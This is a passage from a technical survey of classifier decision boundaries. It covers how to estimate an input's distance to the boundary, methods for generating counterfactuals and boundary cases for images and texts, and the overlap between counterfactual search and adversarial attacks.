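| Straight-line distance, savings in hundreds | $47,460 | $2,006 |
| Sum of the two changes, savings in thousands | $47,500 | $2,000 |
| Larger of the two changes, savings in thousands | $44,290 | $2,430 |

All four points are on the same boundary. An applicant who saw the first would think both features mattered, and one who saw the third would think only income did. The classifier alone doesn't determine which applicant is right. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary leave the choice of measure to practitioners who understand the data. For loans, a sensible unit might be the time an applicant would need to make the change.

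### Estimating the distance for a neural network

A neural network's scores do not change at a constant rate, so the formula for a straight boundary no longer gives the exact distance. The usual estimate assumes that the rate at the input holds all the way to the boundary:

distance(x) ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

In this formula, g is the gap between the top two scores, and its gradient, ∇g, lists how fast the gap changes with each feature. The formula gives a first-order estimate, which is exact for a linear classifier with two classes.

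The estimate can be badly wrong even when the boundary is straight. Suppose the lender cubes its score before comparing it with 0, which changes no decisions because cubing a number keeps its sign. The refused applicant now scores -0.216, and at her position the cubed score changes by at most 1.08 per unit of distance. The estimate is 0.216 / 1.08 = 0.2, a third of the true distance. The gradient still points straight at the nearest boundary point, but the estimate is too small because the cubed score changes more slowly on the way there than it does at the start.

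Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found a similar pattern in a 12-layer network they trained to tell ships from planes in small photographs. They searched for the boundary point closest to each photograph with several optimisation programs, which nearly always gave the same answer. The first-order estimate was too small by a factor of about two for photographs within 0.01 of the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for those farther away.

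The gradient's direction was more useful than the estimated length. Following it until the label changed gave a distance that was on average only 1.06 times the smallest one found. For 7% of the photographs, however, the route left the range of legitimate images before it reached the boundary. The gradient also deviated from the true shortest route, by an angle that tended to grow with the distance. Such an error can add little distance, since a route that is 19 degrees off is only about 6% longer when the boundary is flat.

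*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) reports better results for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The estimate was typically close even in a network with 938 parameters, and it became accurate in one with 6.4 million. But the test used 200 inputs with just ten features each, and all of them lay between the boundaries of two classifiers, so many were probably close to the boundary already. The estimate is most reliable for such nearby inputs. Getting a reliable figure otherwise requires following the gradient and checking where the label changes.

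Computing the exact distance from an input to the boundary is intractable for deep networks in general. Any changed version of the input that the network labels differently gives an upper limit on this distance, because the nearest boundary cannot be farther away than that version.

Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether the gap between the top two scores could rank inputs by distance to the boundary without any gradient. They used networks trained to resist small, deliberately chosen changes, and estimated the distance for 10,000 test photographs by searching for the smallest change that altered each photograph's label. In most of the networks, the two rankings agreed well, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. At that level, about 93% of pairs of photographs come in the same order on both measures. The two exceptions were networks trained with methods that try to increase the distance itself.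 The gap can therefore pick out likely boundary cases with little computation, but only after someone has checked it against measured distances for that network.

### The worst direction and a random one

The distance to the boundary measures a classifier's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction. A random direction is usually much less sensitive. In d dimensions, a direction is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, so the average square is 1/d and a typical number has size about 1/√d. If the boundary is flat, the part of a random direction that points straight at it also has a typical size of about 1/√d. Reaching the boundary in a random direction therefore takes about √d times the shortest distance, or about 28 times for a picture of 784 pixels.

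The figure of 28 is only a rough scale. If the boundary is flat and each random direction is followed both forwards and backwards, about a third of directions reach the boundary within 28 times the shortest distance. For half of them, the boundary is more than 42 times the shortest distance away.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d rule also holds for curved boundaries that do not bend too sharply. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same scaling for these two kinds of noise in linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

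Fawzi and colleagues also considered searching for the best combination of m random directions. The factor then falls to √(d/m), so searching a random 1% of the dimensions reduces it to 10. In four image classifiers, the average distances they measured were within 10% of the prediction. In one example, the random noise needed to change a network's label for a photograph from "cauliflower" to "artichoke" was plainly visible and about 400 times as large as the smallest change.

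These results suggest that the boundaries are nearly flat close to an input, and the two-dimensional slices that Fawzi and colleagues drew support this. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary describe the boundaries of their network as far from linear, but they looked along lines joining boundary points found from different images. A surface can be fairly flat around one image and still bend a lot on the way to another. They also used a different kind of network, which may explain part of the disagreement.

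*Neural Expansion* (2026) measures the distance separately in each direction. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, the internal representation of a photograph typically responded noticeably to changes in only 10 to 15 independent directions. For a simpler network trained on handwritten digits, the average distance over the directions tested rose from about 7 after one pass through the training data to 11.5 after fifty, in the paper's units. But the distance fell in the most sensitive directions, so training made the network steadier against most changes and more sensitive to a few.

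A test with random noise can therefore miss a boundary very close to the input. Even if a hundred random changes of a given size don't change the label, a much smaller one in the right direction may still change it.

### Reacting to the wrong changes

A short distance to the boundary is sometimes appropriate. If an applicant is close to the line between people who would repay and people who would default, a good classifier's boundary should also be close to her. Sensitivity is a problem when a small change to the input changes the output but not the correct label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, for example, changed a network's label for a photograph from "whale" to "turtle" with an alteration that is hard to see.

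*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes the opposite fault, excessive invariance, in which the correct label changes but the classifier's output does not. A lender that looked only at income would have this fault if savings also affected repayment. No change in savings alone would alter its decision, so the distance to the boundary in that direction would be infinite and the lender's decisions would look perfectly stable.

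To find such cases in image classifiers, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network they could run backwards. Its final layer holds the class scores and all the remaining information about the picture, which the classifier does not use. They combined the scores from one picture with the remaining information from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture but received exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. The network was about as accurate as several standard ones, and a gradient search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary network.

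They also trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet they found a flat slice through the space in which any point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without the network changing its label.

Increasing the distance to the boundary can cause this fault. Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label for 87% of the test digits, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered digits by hand within that limit until most looked like other digits to people. The guarantee therefore covered changes that should have altered the label, and the classifier agreed with people's labels on only 12% of the altered pictures.

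The trouble comes from using one distance for all changes. If the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 5 has size 4, there may be changes of size 6 that leave the 3 readable. A classifier that is stable only up to size 4 may change its label on some of those harmless changes, while one stable up to size 6 must miss the change to a 5. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without this problem is as hard as classifying perfectly, because anyone who had such a distance could label every input correctly by copying the label of its nearest example.

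### Equal accuracy, different distances

Accuracy also does not show how far a classifier's inputs are from its boundary. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers that each combined an encoder with a linear head. The encoder was a large pretrained network that converted each input into an embedding. They froze the encoder, meaning they did not train it further, and trained only the linear head, which computes one weighted sum per class, much as the lender does. They used eight encoders and five datasets: simple shapes, handwritten digits, chest X-rays, film reviews, and film posters paired with plot summaries.

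Each classifier was tested with the same kind of search, which starts from an input's embedding and takes steps that raise the score of the runner-up class. The search stays within a fixed radius and stops when the label changes or it runs out of steps. The success rate is the share of inputs whose label changes. The radius, step size and number of steps were the same for every classifier tested on a given collection.

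For each collection, Gemou and colleagues then picked the two encoders that were closest in accuracy.

| Inputs | Encoders | Difference in accuracy (points) | Difference in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | ResNet-50 and ViT | 1 | 53 |
| Film reviews | BERT and RoBERTa | 0 | 19 |
| Handwritten digits | ResNet-50 and ViT | 1 | 65 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 and ViT | 1 | 27 |
| Posters with summaries | CLIP and SigLIP2 | 2 | 15 |

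On the handwritten digits, two encoders had accuracies within 0.01 of each other, but the rates at which the search changed the label differed by 65 percentage points. Part of that gap may arise because the search used the same radius in both embeddings, although a distance of 1 need not represent the same amount of change in each. The same problem arose when the lender changed how it recorded savings.

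Replacing only the head avoids this problem, because the embedding and its units stay the same. Gemou and colleagues retrained heads from different random starting weights. With the BERT encoder on film reviews, the success rate varied by 33 points while accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places. The largest spread was 59 points, for posters and summaries, with accuracies within 2 points. The smallest was 6 points, for the ViT encoder on X-rays. With another encoder on the X-rays, the success rate varied by 36 points, but accuracy also varied by 14 points, so those heads were not equally good.

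The search may account for some of this variation. It raises the runner-up's score without accounting for the current class's score, so it does not generally take the shortest path to the boundary between them. Adding the same weights to every class's sum would shift all the scores equally and change no label, but it would send the search in a different direction. Two heads with identical boundaries could therefore have different success rates. Gemou and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed broadly stable when they varied the optimiser, radius, step size and number of steps, but those checks did not change which score the search raises.

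They also measured the boundary distance directly, with the first-order estimate. Because the heads are linear, this estimate equals the exact distance within the embedding to the boundary with the runner-up class. Penalising large weights more heavily during training shifted the average distance but barely changed accuracy. Larger distances went with lower success rates on every collection.

They also measured data support, which is how close a point lies to real examples of the class it is supposed to belong to. They used the distance to the 20th-nearest example of the runner-up class, so that a single stray example could not make a region look well supported.

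The boundary point nearest the query can have less support in the data than one farther away. In the lender's files, the nearest boundary point, (4.48, 2.36), is 0.63 from the approved applicant at (5, 2). Raising income alone reaches the boundary at (4.75, 2), which is farther from the query but only 0.25 from that applicant.

Gemou and colleagues counted a label change as supported if the search ended close enough to real examples of the new class. Classifiers differed in how many of their label changes were supported. On the X-rays, the search failed more often and produced fewer supported changes. The rate of supported changes closely followed the overall success rate. The researchers take this as a sign that success depends on reaching regions near real examples of the new class. But supported changes are a subset of all changes, so the two rates would tend to rise together anyway.

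Better evidence comes from predicting the search's results on held-out examples. Boundary distance predicted success far better than accuracy or training loss, and adding data support improved the predictions further. In one illustration, the standard search failed to turn an 8 into a 3 and ended 11.32 from examples of 3s. A version that also moved towards real 3s changed the label and ended 6.06 away, although it also had its own step size and radius.

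All of these searches change embeddings, so a search may end at a point that the encoder would not produce from any picture or review. The pictures Gemou and colleagues show beside those points are the nearest real training examples.

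## Generating boundary cases

Retrieval can find only existing cases, but anyone who can run the lender's classifier can make up an applicant and see how it classifies her. There are countless possible inputs, so choosing which to try is hard. Methods for choosing them differ mainly in how much information about the classifier they require.

### Halving the gap between two inputs

The simplest method, bisection, needs only the classifier's labels. It starts with two inputs from different classes and repeatedly tests the point halfway between them. The lender refused the applicant at (4, 2) and approved the one at (5, 2). The halfway point, (4.5, 2), scores -0.2 and is refused, so the decision must change somewhere between 4.5 and 5. The next halfway point, (4.75, 2), scores 0, so it lies on the boundary. A search rarely lands exactly on the boundary, but each test halves the remaining gap,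 so ten tests would narrow a $10,000 difference in income to less than $10.

The point that bisection found is 0.75 from the query, although the nearest boundary point is 0.6 away. Bisection searches along a single line, so it gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, and a different partner for the query would give a different limit. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection may not find the crossing closest to the query.

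Pictures cause two more problems. The midpoint between a picture of trousers and a picture of a pullover is a faint image of both garments on top of each other, unlike any picture in the data. The classifier may also put this mixture in a third class, and then its label doesn't determine which half of the line the search should keep.

DeepDIG, a method by Karimi and colleagues, reduces both problems by first making two similar pictures on opposite sides of the boundary. It uses autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. To find the boundary between 1s and 2s, the first autoencoder learns to reconstruct pictures of 1s while keeping this sum small:

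‖x - A(x)‖² + α × (penalty for A(x) not being labelled a 2)

Here x is the original picture, A(x) is its reconstruction, and α sets how much the label matters compared with the resemblance. The result is a slightly altered 1 that the classifier labels a 2. A second autoencoder slightly alters that picture until the classifier labels it a 1 again. DeepDIG then bisects between the two altered pictures until the classifier's probabilities for the two classes differ by less than 0.0001.

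Karimi and colleagues compared this with bisecting between random training pictures, and with bisecting between each picture and its nearest neighbour of the other class in the classifier's embedding. The table gives the share of pairs for which bisection reached the boundary without encountering a third class.

| Classes | Network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Nearest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | convolutional | 98.7% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
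| 1 and 2 | fully connected | 99.2% | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| Car and bird | ResNet | 70.6% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| Car and bird | GoogleNet | 73.7% | 14.0% | 38.5% |

Starting from the nearest real pictures did not reliably improve the results, and in one network it did much worse than starting from random ones. DeepDIG succeeded far more often, but it needs training pictures, the classifier's gradients, and new autoencoders for each direction between each pair of classes, which makes 90 directions for ten classes. Karimi and colleagues judged by eye whether the results looked real. The digits and clothes did, but the cars and birds had lost their colours.

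### Crossing the boundary without going far

Wachter and colleagues wrote the search for a counterfactual as a single minimisation problem:

minimise λ(f(x') - y')² + d(x, x')

The search adjusts x', a changed version of the query x, to minimise the sum of two terms. The first term penalises any gap between the classifier's score for x' and a target score y'. The second is the distance between x' and x. The number λ weights the first term, and the search raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target.

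For the refused applicant, the target score is 0. If d is the squared straight-line distance, the best x' for each of three values of λ is as follows.

| λ | Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $42,400 | $2,180 | -0.300 |
| 9 | $44,320 | $2,324 | -0.060 |
| 99 | $44,752 | $2,356 | -0.006 |

The score gets closer to 0, but the lender would refuse all three. However large λ is, the last small step increases the distance more than it reduces the penalty. To get an approval, the target would have to be slightly above the threshold. With a target of 0.01, for example, λ = 99 is enough.

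For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, then adding up the results. For example, if incomes are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 20, the median is 5 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 15. The median absolute deviation is the median of those distances, which is 1. The applicant with an income of 20 hardly affects it. Adding up the changes instead of squaring them also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter.

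Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score (LSAT) and their race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. For each student, they searched for the closest inputs that would give an average predicted grade. With plain squared distance, the search gave students race values of 0.3, 0.9 or -1.0. They then ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and at 1, and kept the closer answer. This removed the impossible race values, but the new answers included grade averages of -1.6 and 8.4, because a one-point change in grade average counted the same as a one-point change in LSAT score, which has a much wider range.

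With the recommended distance, the counterfactuals left the grade average unchanged for all five students shown. One counterfactual was that a student would have an average predicted grade if their LSAT score were 33.5 and they were "white". This is direct evidence that the network's output depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to cross the boundary.

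The method needs gradients in practice, and it can get stuck at a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result, and they suggest showing the others as alternatives. Fixing discrete features in separate runs also soon requires a lot of computation, because each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of runs, so ten of them would take 1,024.

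### Flip points

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call any point on the boundary between two classes a flip point and search for the one closest to the query. With two classes, they minimise the distance while requiring both classes to have a probability of exactly 1/2, so there is no λ to tune.

An ordinary optimisation program can often solve this problem by starting at the query and using the network's gradients. If it fails, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary change the network so that the query is on the boundary. They then change the network back in up to ten steps, starting each search from the flip point found in the previous step.

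For example, replacing the constant -5 in the lender's formula with -4.4 gives the applicant at (4, 2) a score of exactly 0, which puts her on the boundary. Changing the constant to -4.7 moves her nearest boundary point to (4.24, 2.18), and restoring -5 moves it to (4.48, 2.36), her closest flip point under the original formula. For a neural network, following the boundary like this makes the search easier but doesn't guarantee that it ends at the closest flip point.

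Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also used the distance to the closest flip point to judge whether a label was likely to be correct. The usual indicator is the softmax score, which people often read as the network's confidence. Softmax converts a network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In two networks that classify handwritten digits, softmax scores ranged from 31% to 100% for mistakes and from 37% to 100% for correct labels. The mistakes almost always lay close to the boundary, but more than 73% of them had a softmax score of 80% or higher.

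One network, for example, labelled an 8 as a 3 with a softmax score of 98%. The image was only 0.16 from the boundary with the 8s, and 0.56 from the next closest boundary, with the 5s. When a misclassified digit was close to a boundary, the closest boundary was always the one with the correct class, apart from a few ties.

The same pattern appeared in a network that classified breast tumours as benign or malignant. In the test set, misclassified tumours were on average 0.022 from the boundary and correctly classified ones 0.103, while every mistake had a softmax score of at least 97.4%. However, the 0.022 average comes from only about six mistakes, because the network classified 94.7% of the roughly 114 test tumours correctly.

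A short distance is therefore a useful warning that a label may be wrong. But softmax scores were a weak baseline here, because these networks fitted their training data perfectly, which tends to push the scores towards 100% whether or not the label is correct. A long distance also doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary expect unusual training examples to be mistakes far from the boundary, although they did not test this.

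The closest flip point can also be a poor explanation. For one person whom a network classified as earning more than $50,000, it changed six features, including weekly working hours from 60 to 59.8, race from white to Asian or Pacific Islander, and marital status from having a civilian spouse to having a spouse in the armed forces. An auditor would want to know that race was among the changes, but the person could do little with the list.

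In *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020) also search with most features held fixed, which makes the results easier to use. If only one continuous feature can change, bisection along that feature is enough. In a sample report, a model recommends refusing bail to an unemployed 40-year-old man with two prior arrests. The recommendation would stay the same if he had a job, or if he had only one prior arrest. It would change if he were at least 54 or had no prior arrests. The smallest change overall that would alter the recommendation is for him to be 45 with one prior arrest.

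The report combines "even if" and "if only" statements about the same features, so the man learns that one fewer arrest would not be enough by itself but would be if he were also five years older.

### When only the outputs are available

A customer or an outside auditor may be able to submit inputs and see labels, but have no gradients and no data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed the Growing Spheres algorithm for this situation. It has two stages:

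1. Scatter random points in a small ball around the query. If any of them gets a different label, halve the ball's radius and try again until none does. Then scatter points in a series of thin shells, each farther out than the last, until one contains a point with a different label. Keep the closest such point.
2. Find the feature that changed least and restore its original value. If the label is still different, do the same with the next smallest change. Stop when restoring a feature would bring back the query's label.

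Suppose the first stage finds an approved applicant at (4.5, 2.35). The smaller change is in savings, but restoring savings to 2 gives a score of -0.2, which means refusal. The second stage then stops, and the explanation includes both features. The second stage cannot find that $3,000 in savings would have been enough without any change in income, because it can only remove changes that the first stage made.

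Laugel and colleagues applied the algorithm to a random forest that predicts from 58 features whether an article on the news site Mashable will get more than 1,400 shares. The forest predicted that "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders" would not. The prediction would have changed if the least popular Mashable article it referred to had received 2,016 more shares and the most popular articles using its keywords had received 913 more on average. The explanations used at most nine of the 58 features for 80% of the test articles, and never more than 17.

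The results were less clear for a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 8s from 9s. Many of the changed pixels were at the bottom left, where closing a loop turns a 9 into an 8. But others were in places that make no sense to a person, and one altered 9 that the classifier labelled an 8 still looked like a noisy 9. Laugel and colleagues suggest that the stray pixels may show that the classifier learned an inaccurate boundary.

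The search itself could also produce stray pixels. In 784 dimensions, even the best of 10,000 random directions typically reaches a flat boundary at about seven times the shortest distance, so most of the change does not help to cross it. The second stage removes much of this excess, but it stops at the first pixel it cannot restore, even if it could still restore others. A stray pixel in the result is therefore weak evidence about the classifier, unless someone checks that restoring that pixel alone changes the label.

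### Several counterfactuals at once

One counterfactual may suggest something that the person cannot do. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, extended Wachter and colleagues' formula to find several different ones together. Their method, DiCE, minimises

(average penalty for the wrong label) + λ1 × (average distance from the query) - λ2 × (diversity)

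The penalty falls to zero once a counterfactual is a set margin past the threshold. A penalty based on the gap to a perfect score would instead push every counterfactual far into the other class.

To calculate diversity, DiCE fills a square table K with one entry for each pair of counterfactuals:

K(i, j) = 1 / (1 + distance between i and j)

Diversity is the determinant of this table, a single number calculated from all its entries. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, it is 1 - 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 when they are identical. For the refused applicant, raising income to $47,500 and raising it to $47,600 are almost the same advice. Adding up the differences gives D = 0.01 and a diversity of about 0.02. Raising income to $47,500 and raising savings to $3,000 are separate options, with D = 1.75 and a diversity of about 0.87. Diversity can never exceed 1, so moving two counterfactuals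 farther apart increases it less and less.

Mothilal and colleagues used DiCE on four datasets about income, credit, loans and bail. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were distinct and changed the label, even when they asked for ten. Methods without the diversity term increasingly produced duplicates or failed. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were farther from the query.

Some counterfactuals were also impossible to act on. For a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education, one counterfactual in the higher income group was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. On the income data, more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age by the years needed to earn it. Mothilal and colleagues filter out such cases after generating them. The method also needs access to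 the classifier's gradients.

They also wanted to know whether a set of counterfactuals would help someone predict the classifier's other decisions. They used a simple model as a stand-in for human participants. It uses only the query and its counterfactuals, and gives any new input the label of whichever of these is closest. They drew 1,000 random points around each query and compared the stand-in's labels with the classifier's.

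The stand-in was compared with LIME, a widely used method that tests thousands of random variations of the query and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Both were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted label changes that are real with the share of real label changes that are predicted, and ranges from 0 to 1. Near the query on the income data, the stand-in with four counterfactuals scored 0.44 and LIME scored 0.19. The stand-in also did better in most other settings.

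However, the stand-in did about as well with counterfactuals from the methods without a diversity term, except on the loan data. Two counterfactuals also seemed enough for a reasonable score. Diverse counterfactuals give people more options, but this test provides little evidence that people learn more about the boundary from them.

The stand-in's predictions may also differ from a person's. Given only the refused applicant at (4, 2) and an approved one at (4.75, 2), it puts the boundary halfway between them, at an income of $43,750. The true boundary is at $47,500, exactly where the counterfactual lies. To place it correctly, the stand-in would need a counterfactual at $55,000, twice as far from the refused applicant as the boundary is. Counterfactuals that overshoot the boundary therefore score better on this test. Adding a refused applicant at $47,000 would largely correct the error, but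 DiCE generates cases only on the other side of the boundary. Mothilal and colleagues call a study with people the real test and leave it to later work.

### Evolving pairs along a frontier

The methods so far look for the boundary near one query. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) wanted to show software engineers much more of the boundary. Their tool, DeepJanus, generates pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and the other incorrectly. They call the set of these pairs the frontier of behaviours.

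For handwritten digits, DeepJanus first converts a picture into smooth curves, so that moving one of the points that define a curve bends a pen stroke instead of adding noise. It then makes a pair from two copies of a correctly labelled 5, one of them slightly changed. In each generation it changes one member of a pair at random, and it keeps the pairs that do best on two measures.

The first measure is a pair's distance from the most similar pair already in an archive, minus a constant times the distance between the pair's two members. It favours pairs that are unlike earlier finds but whose members resemble each other. The second measure uses a margin, which is the classifier's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other. The margin is positive for a correct label and negative for a wrong one. DeepJanus multiplies the two members' margins and tries to reduce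 the product if it is positive, as with margins of 0.5 and 0.2, which give 0.1. If the product is negative, the classifier has labelled one member correctly and the other wrongly, and the pair can enter the archive.

This method requires confidence scores, a way to represent inputs as adjustable shapes, and a lot of computation, but no gradients. Riccio and Tonella used 100 pairs and 4,000 generations for each run on the digits.

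DeepJanus assumes that a digit stays the same digit when its shape is bent. If the bending turns a 5 into a 6 and the classifier labels it a 6, DeepJanus counts a correct answer as a mistake. To check this assumption, Riccio and Tonella asked people to read 90 misclassified frontier digits from each of two classifiers, with accuracies of 99.11% and 84.34%. People recognised the original digit in 69 of the pictures from the more accurate classifier and 82 of those from the less accurate one. They were also much less sure of the digits they recognised from the more accurate classifier.

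The better classifier's mistakes thus lay closer to the true class boundary, where people hesitate too. But people could read about three quarters of the digits it got wrong, so its decision boundary was still very different from theirs. The contrast was sharper for a simulated car that steers by camera. Only 1 of 142 roads at the frontier of a well-trained system met American guidelines on how tight a curve may be, compared with 56 of 229 for a poorly trained system.

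Riccio and Tonella also compared how far each digit classifier's frontier was from a standard printed digit. The average distance of the misclassified digits was 10.60 for the better classifier and 10.33 for the worse one. The difference was statistically significant but very small, so the pictures are a better guide to a classifier's quality than this distance.

### Searching inside a model of the data

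DeepJanus can bend digits because people already know how to describe them as curves. Most pictures have no such ready-made description, but a network can learn one from examples. A generative model turns a short list of numbers into a picture that resembles its training data. The possible lists form the model's latent space, and a small change to the numbers usually changes the shape of something in the picture instead of adding noise.

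In *Human-in-the-loop model explanation via verbatim boundary identification in generated neighborhoods*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2021) used a variational autoencoder, which is suited to generating new examples, to describe each digit with ten numbers. They took a misclassified digit, changed its numbers in steps, and coloured each picture by the label the classifier gave it. They found three ways across the boundary between the 4s and the 9s, involving the size of the loop, how tightly it closed, and how straight the line was. They also drew a path from a similar digit of one class, through the misclassified one, to a similar digit of the other class.

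This approach shows people the classifier's actual labels, without using a simpler model to approximate them. But Zeng and colleagues presented only a few cases and did not test whether they help anyone. The approach can also show only changes that the autoencoder has learned to make, so if the classifier is sensitive to faint noise that the autoencoder smooths away, the pictures will not show that sensitivity.

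In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns across a whole boundary using GASTeN, a version of a generative adversarial network. Such a network trains a generator to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. GASTeN also trains the generator to make pictures that the classifier rates as about equally likely to belong to either of two classes.

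Gomes and colleagues studied five pairs of classes, such as 7s and 1s or sneakers and sandals, with three classifiers for each pair. For each of these fifteen combinations, they generated 15,000 pictures and kept only those close to the boundary, about 2,100 (14%) on average.

The remaining pictures were much less realistic by the usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they match. It rose by 250 points on average. Some rise is expected even if each picture is a plausible drawing, because a set of ambiguous digits differs from a set of mostly clear ones, and because the distance tends to be higher for smaller sets. Still, some of the pictures looked like noise, and Gomes and colleagues conclude that GASTeN is inefficient at producing pictures near the boundary.

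Gomes and colleagues then grouped the remaining pictures by the classifier's embedding and chose the most central picture from each group. The groups were clearest in the task of distinguishing 7s from 1s. The chosen pictures in that task varied in slant, but all lacked part of the top stroke of the 7. The researchers suggest that the classifier has difficulty learning this feature.

A single boundary case could not show this pattern. The pattern is not necessarily a fault. A 7 without its top stroke also looks like a 1 to people, so the classifier's decision boundary may be close to the true one.

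GASTeN works with two classes at a time. In a classifier with many classes, a tester may want to reach the boundary with one particular class, but DeepJanus accepts any wrong answer. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) steers pictures from their original class towards a chosen one. It uses a type of generative adversarial network that separates broad attributes of a picture from its random details, and searches for pictures to which the classifier gives both classes nearly equal probability. It doesn't limit how much a picture may change, so the results show which pictures are ambiguous to the classifier but not how close any original picture was to the boundary.

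Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture a little at a time, offer another way to keep the results realistic. To make a counterfactual, one can add noise to the query and let the model remove it, while using the classifier's gradient to push each step towards another class. The label may not change if too little noise is added, but too much may cause the model to redraw parts of the picture unrelated to the label.

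A realistic result also doesn't prove that the classifier's boundary is sensible. A generator that produces only plausible pictures will miss a boundary point that looks like noise, even if that point is much closer to the query. This is acceptable for giving advice or an understandable contrast, but not for measuring sensitivity.

### Texts

Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. LIME varies a text by deleting words at random, but this tends to leave broken sentences, and short texts have few words to delete. *XPROAX* (Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, 2021) instead searches a latent space, where an autoencoder represents each text as a list of numbers. The autoencoder learns to restore damaged texts, which makes it more likely to give similar texts similar lists.

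The search begins with real texts. XPROAX takes the texts closest to the query that the classifier puts in the other class and uses them as landmarks. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick two landmarks at random and generate texts at points along the line between them.
2. Run the classifier on each text and keep those in the other class.
3. Generate more texts along the lines from these to the query.
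4. Add the closest text in the other class to the next set of landmarks.

The first step adds variety, since new texts can combine features of several landmarks. The third step moves towards the query and so towards the boundary. The search ends when it stops finding closer texts or reaches a set limit.

XPROAX then shows some of the closest texts from both classes. It is one of the few methods here that also produce cases on the query's own side of the boundary. It also fits a weighted sum of words to the classifier's output on these texts, giving more influence to those closest to the query. The explanation can therefore include words that are not in the query but would have changed its label. This word-by-word summary ignores word order, so it can miss the difference between "not good, just cheap" and "not just cheap, good", which the example texts preserve.

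The method needs the classifier's probabilities and a collection of texts on the same subject, but no gradients. Its weak point is the autoencoder. If the autoencoder cannot reproduce the query accurately, the search starts from a different text, which might have a different label. Neighbouring points in the latent space can also produce sentences that differ by several words, so nobody can tell which word changed the label.

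A follow-up, *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023), introduces XPROB, an alternative that doesn't use the autoencoder. It edits existing texts step by step, using the neighbouring words to decide which edits fit. A person can follow each edit, which is impossible with a move through latent space. A large language model can also write such edits, usually more fluently, but it may change more than it needs to or fail to change the label. Users still have to run the classifier on every version, then undo the edits one at a time to see which were necessary.

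## When a boundary case is informative

A generated input can get a different label from the query, lie as close to the query as possible, and still be useless as an explanation. The photograph whose label changed from "whale" to "turtle" is an example, because the alteration is so hard to see. It is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, though a person would still give it the original label.

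Adversarial examples are the basis of an objection to explaining classifiers with counterfactuals:

1. A counterfactual is the input nearest to the query that gets a different label.
2. An adversarial example fits the same description.
3. People learn nothing they can use from an adversarial example.
4. So people may learn nothing they can use from the nearest counterfactual.

### The same search under two names

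In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) treat the search for a counterfactual and the search for an attack as the same problem of finding the smallest change to the query that changes its label. DeepFool, the source of the earlier definition of distance to the boundary, is a method for attacking classifiers. For the invented lender's refused applicant at (4, 2), both DeepFool and Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual search move toward the nearest boundary point, (4.48, 2.36). The calculation is the same whether she plans to earn the money or lie about it on the form.

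Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked this out for any score that is a weighted sum. They put the weight λ on the distance instead of on the penalty for missing the target score. With squared distance, their formula for the counterfactual search simplifies to

change = (target - s) w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

while DeepFool's step is -s w / ‖w‖². With a target of 0, the two coincide as λ shrinks to zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues also give a particular positive λ at which the match is supposed to be exact. This looks like a slip, because with any positive λ the counterfactual stops short of the boundary, and for the lender, whose weights have length 1, their expression for λ divides by zero. The two methods still agree as closely as anyone likes.

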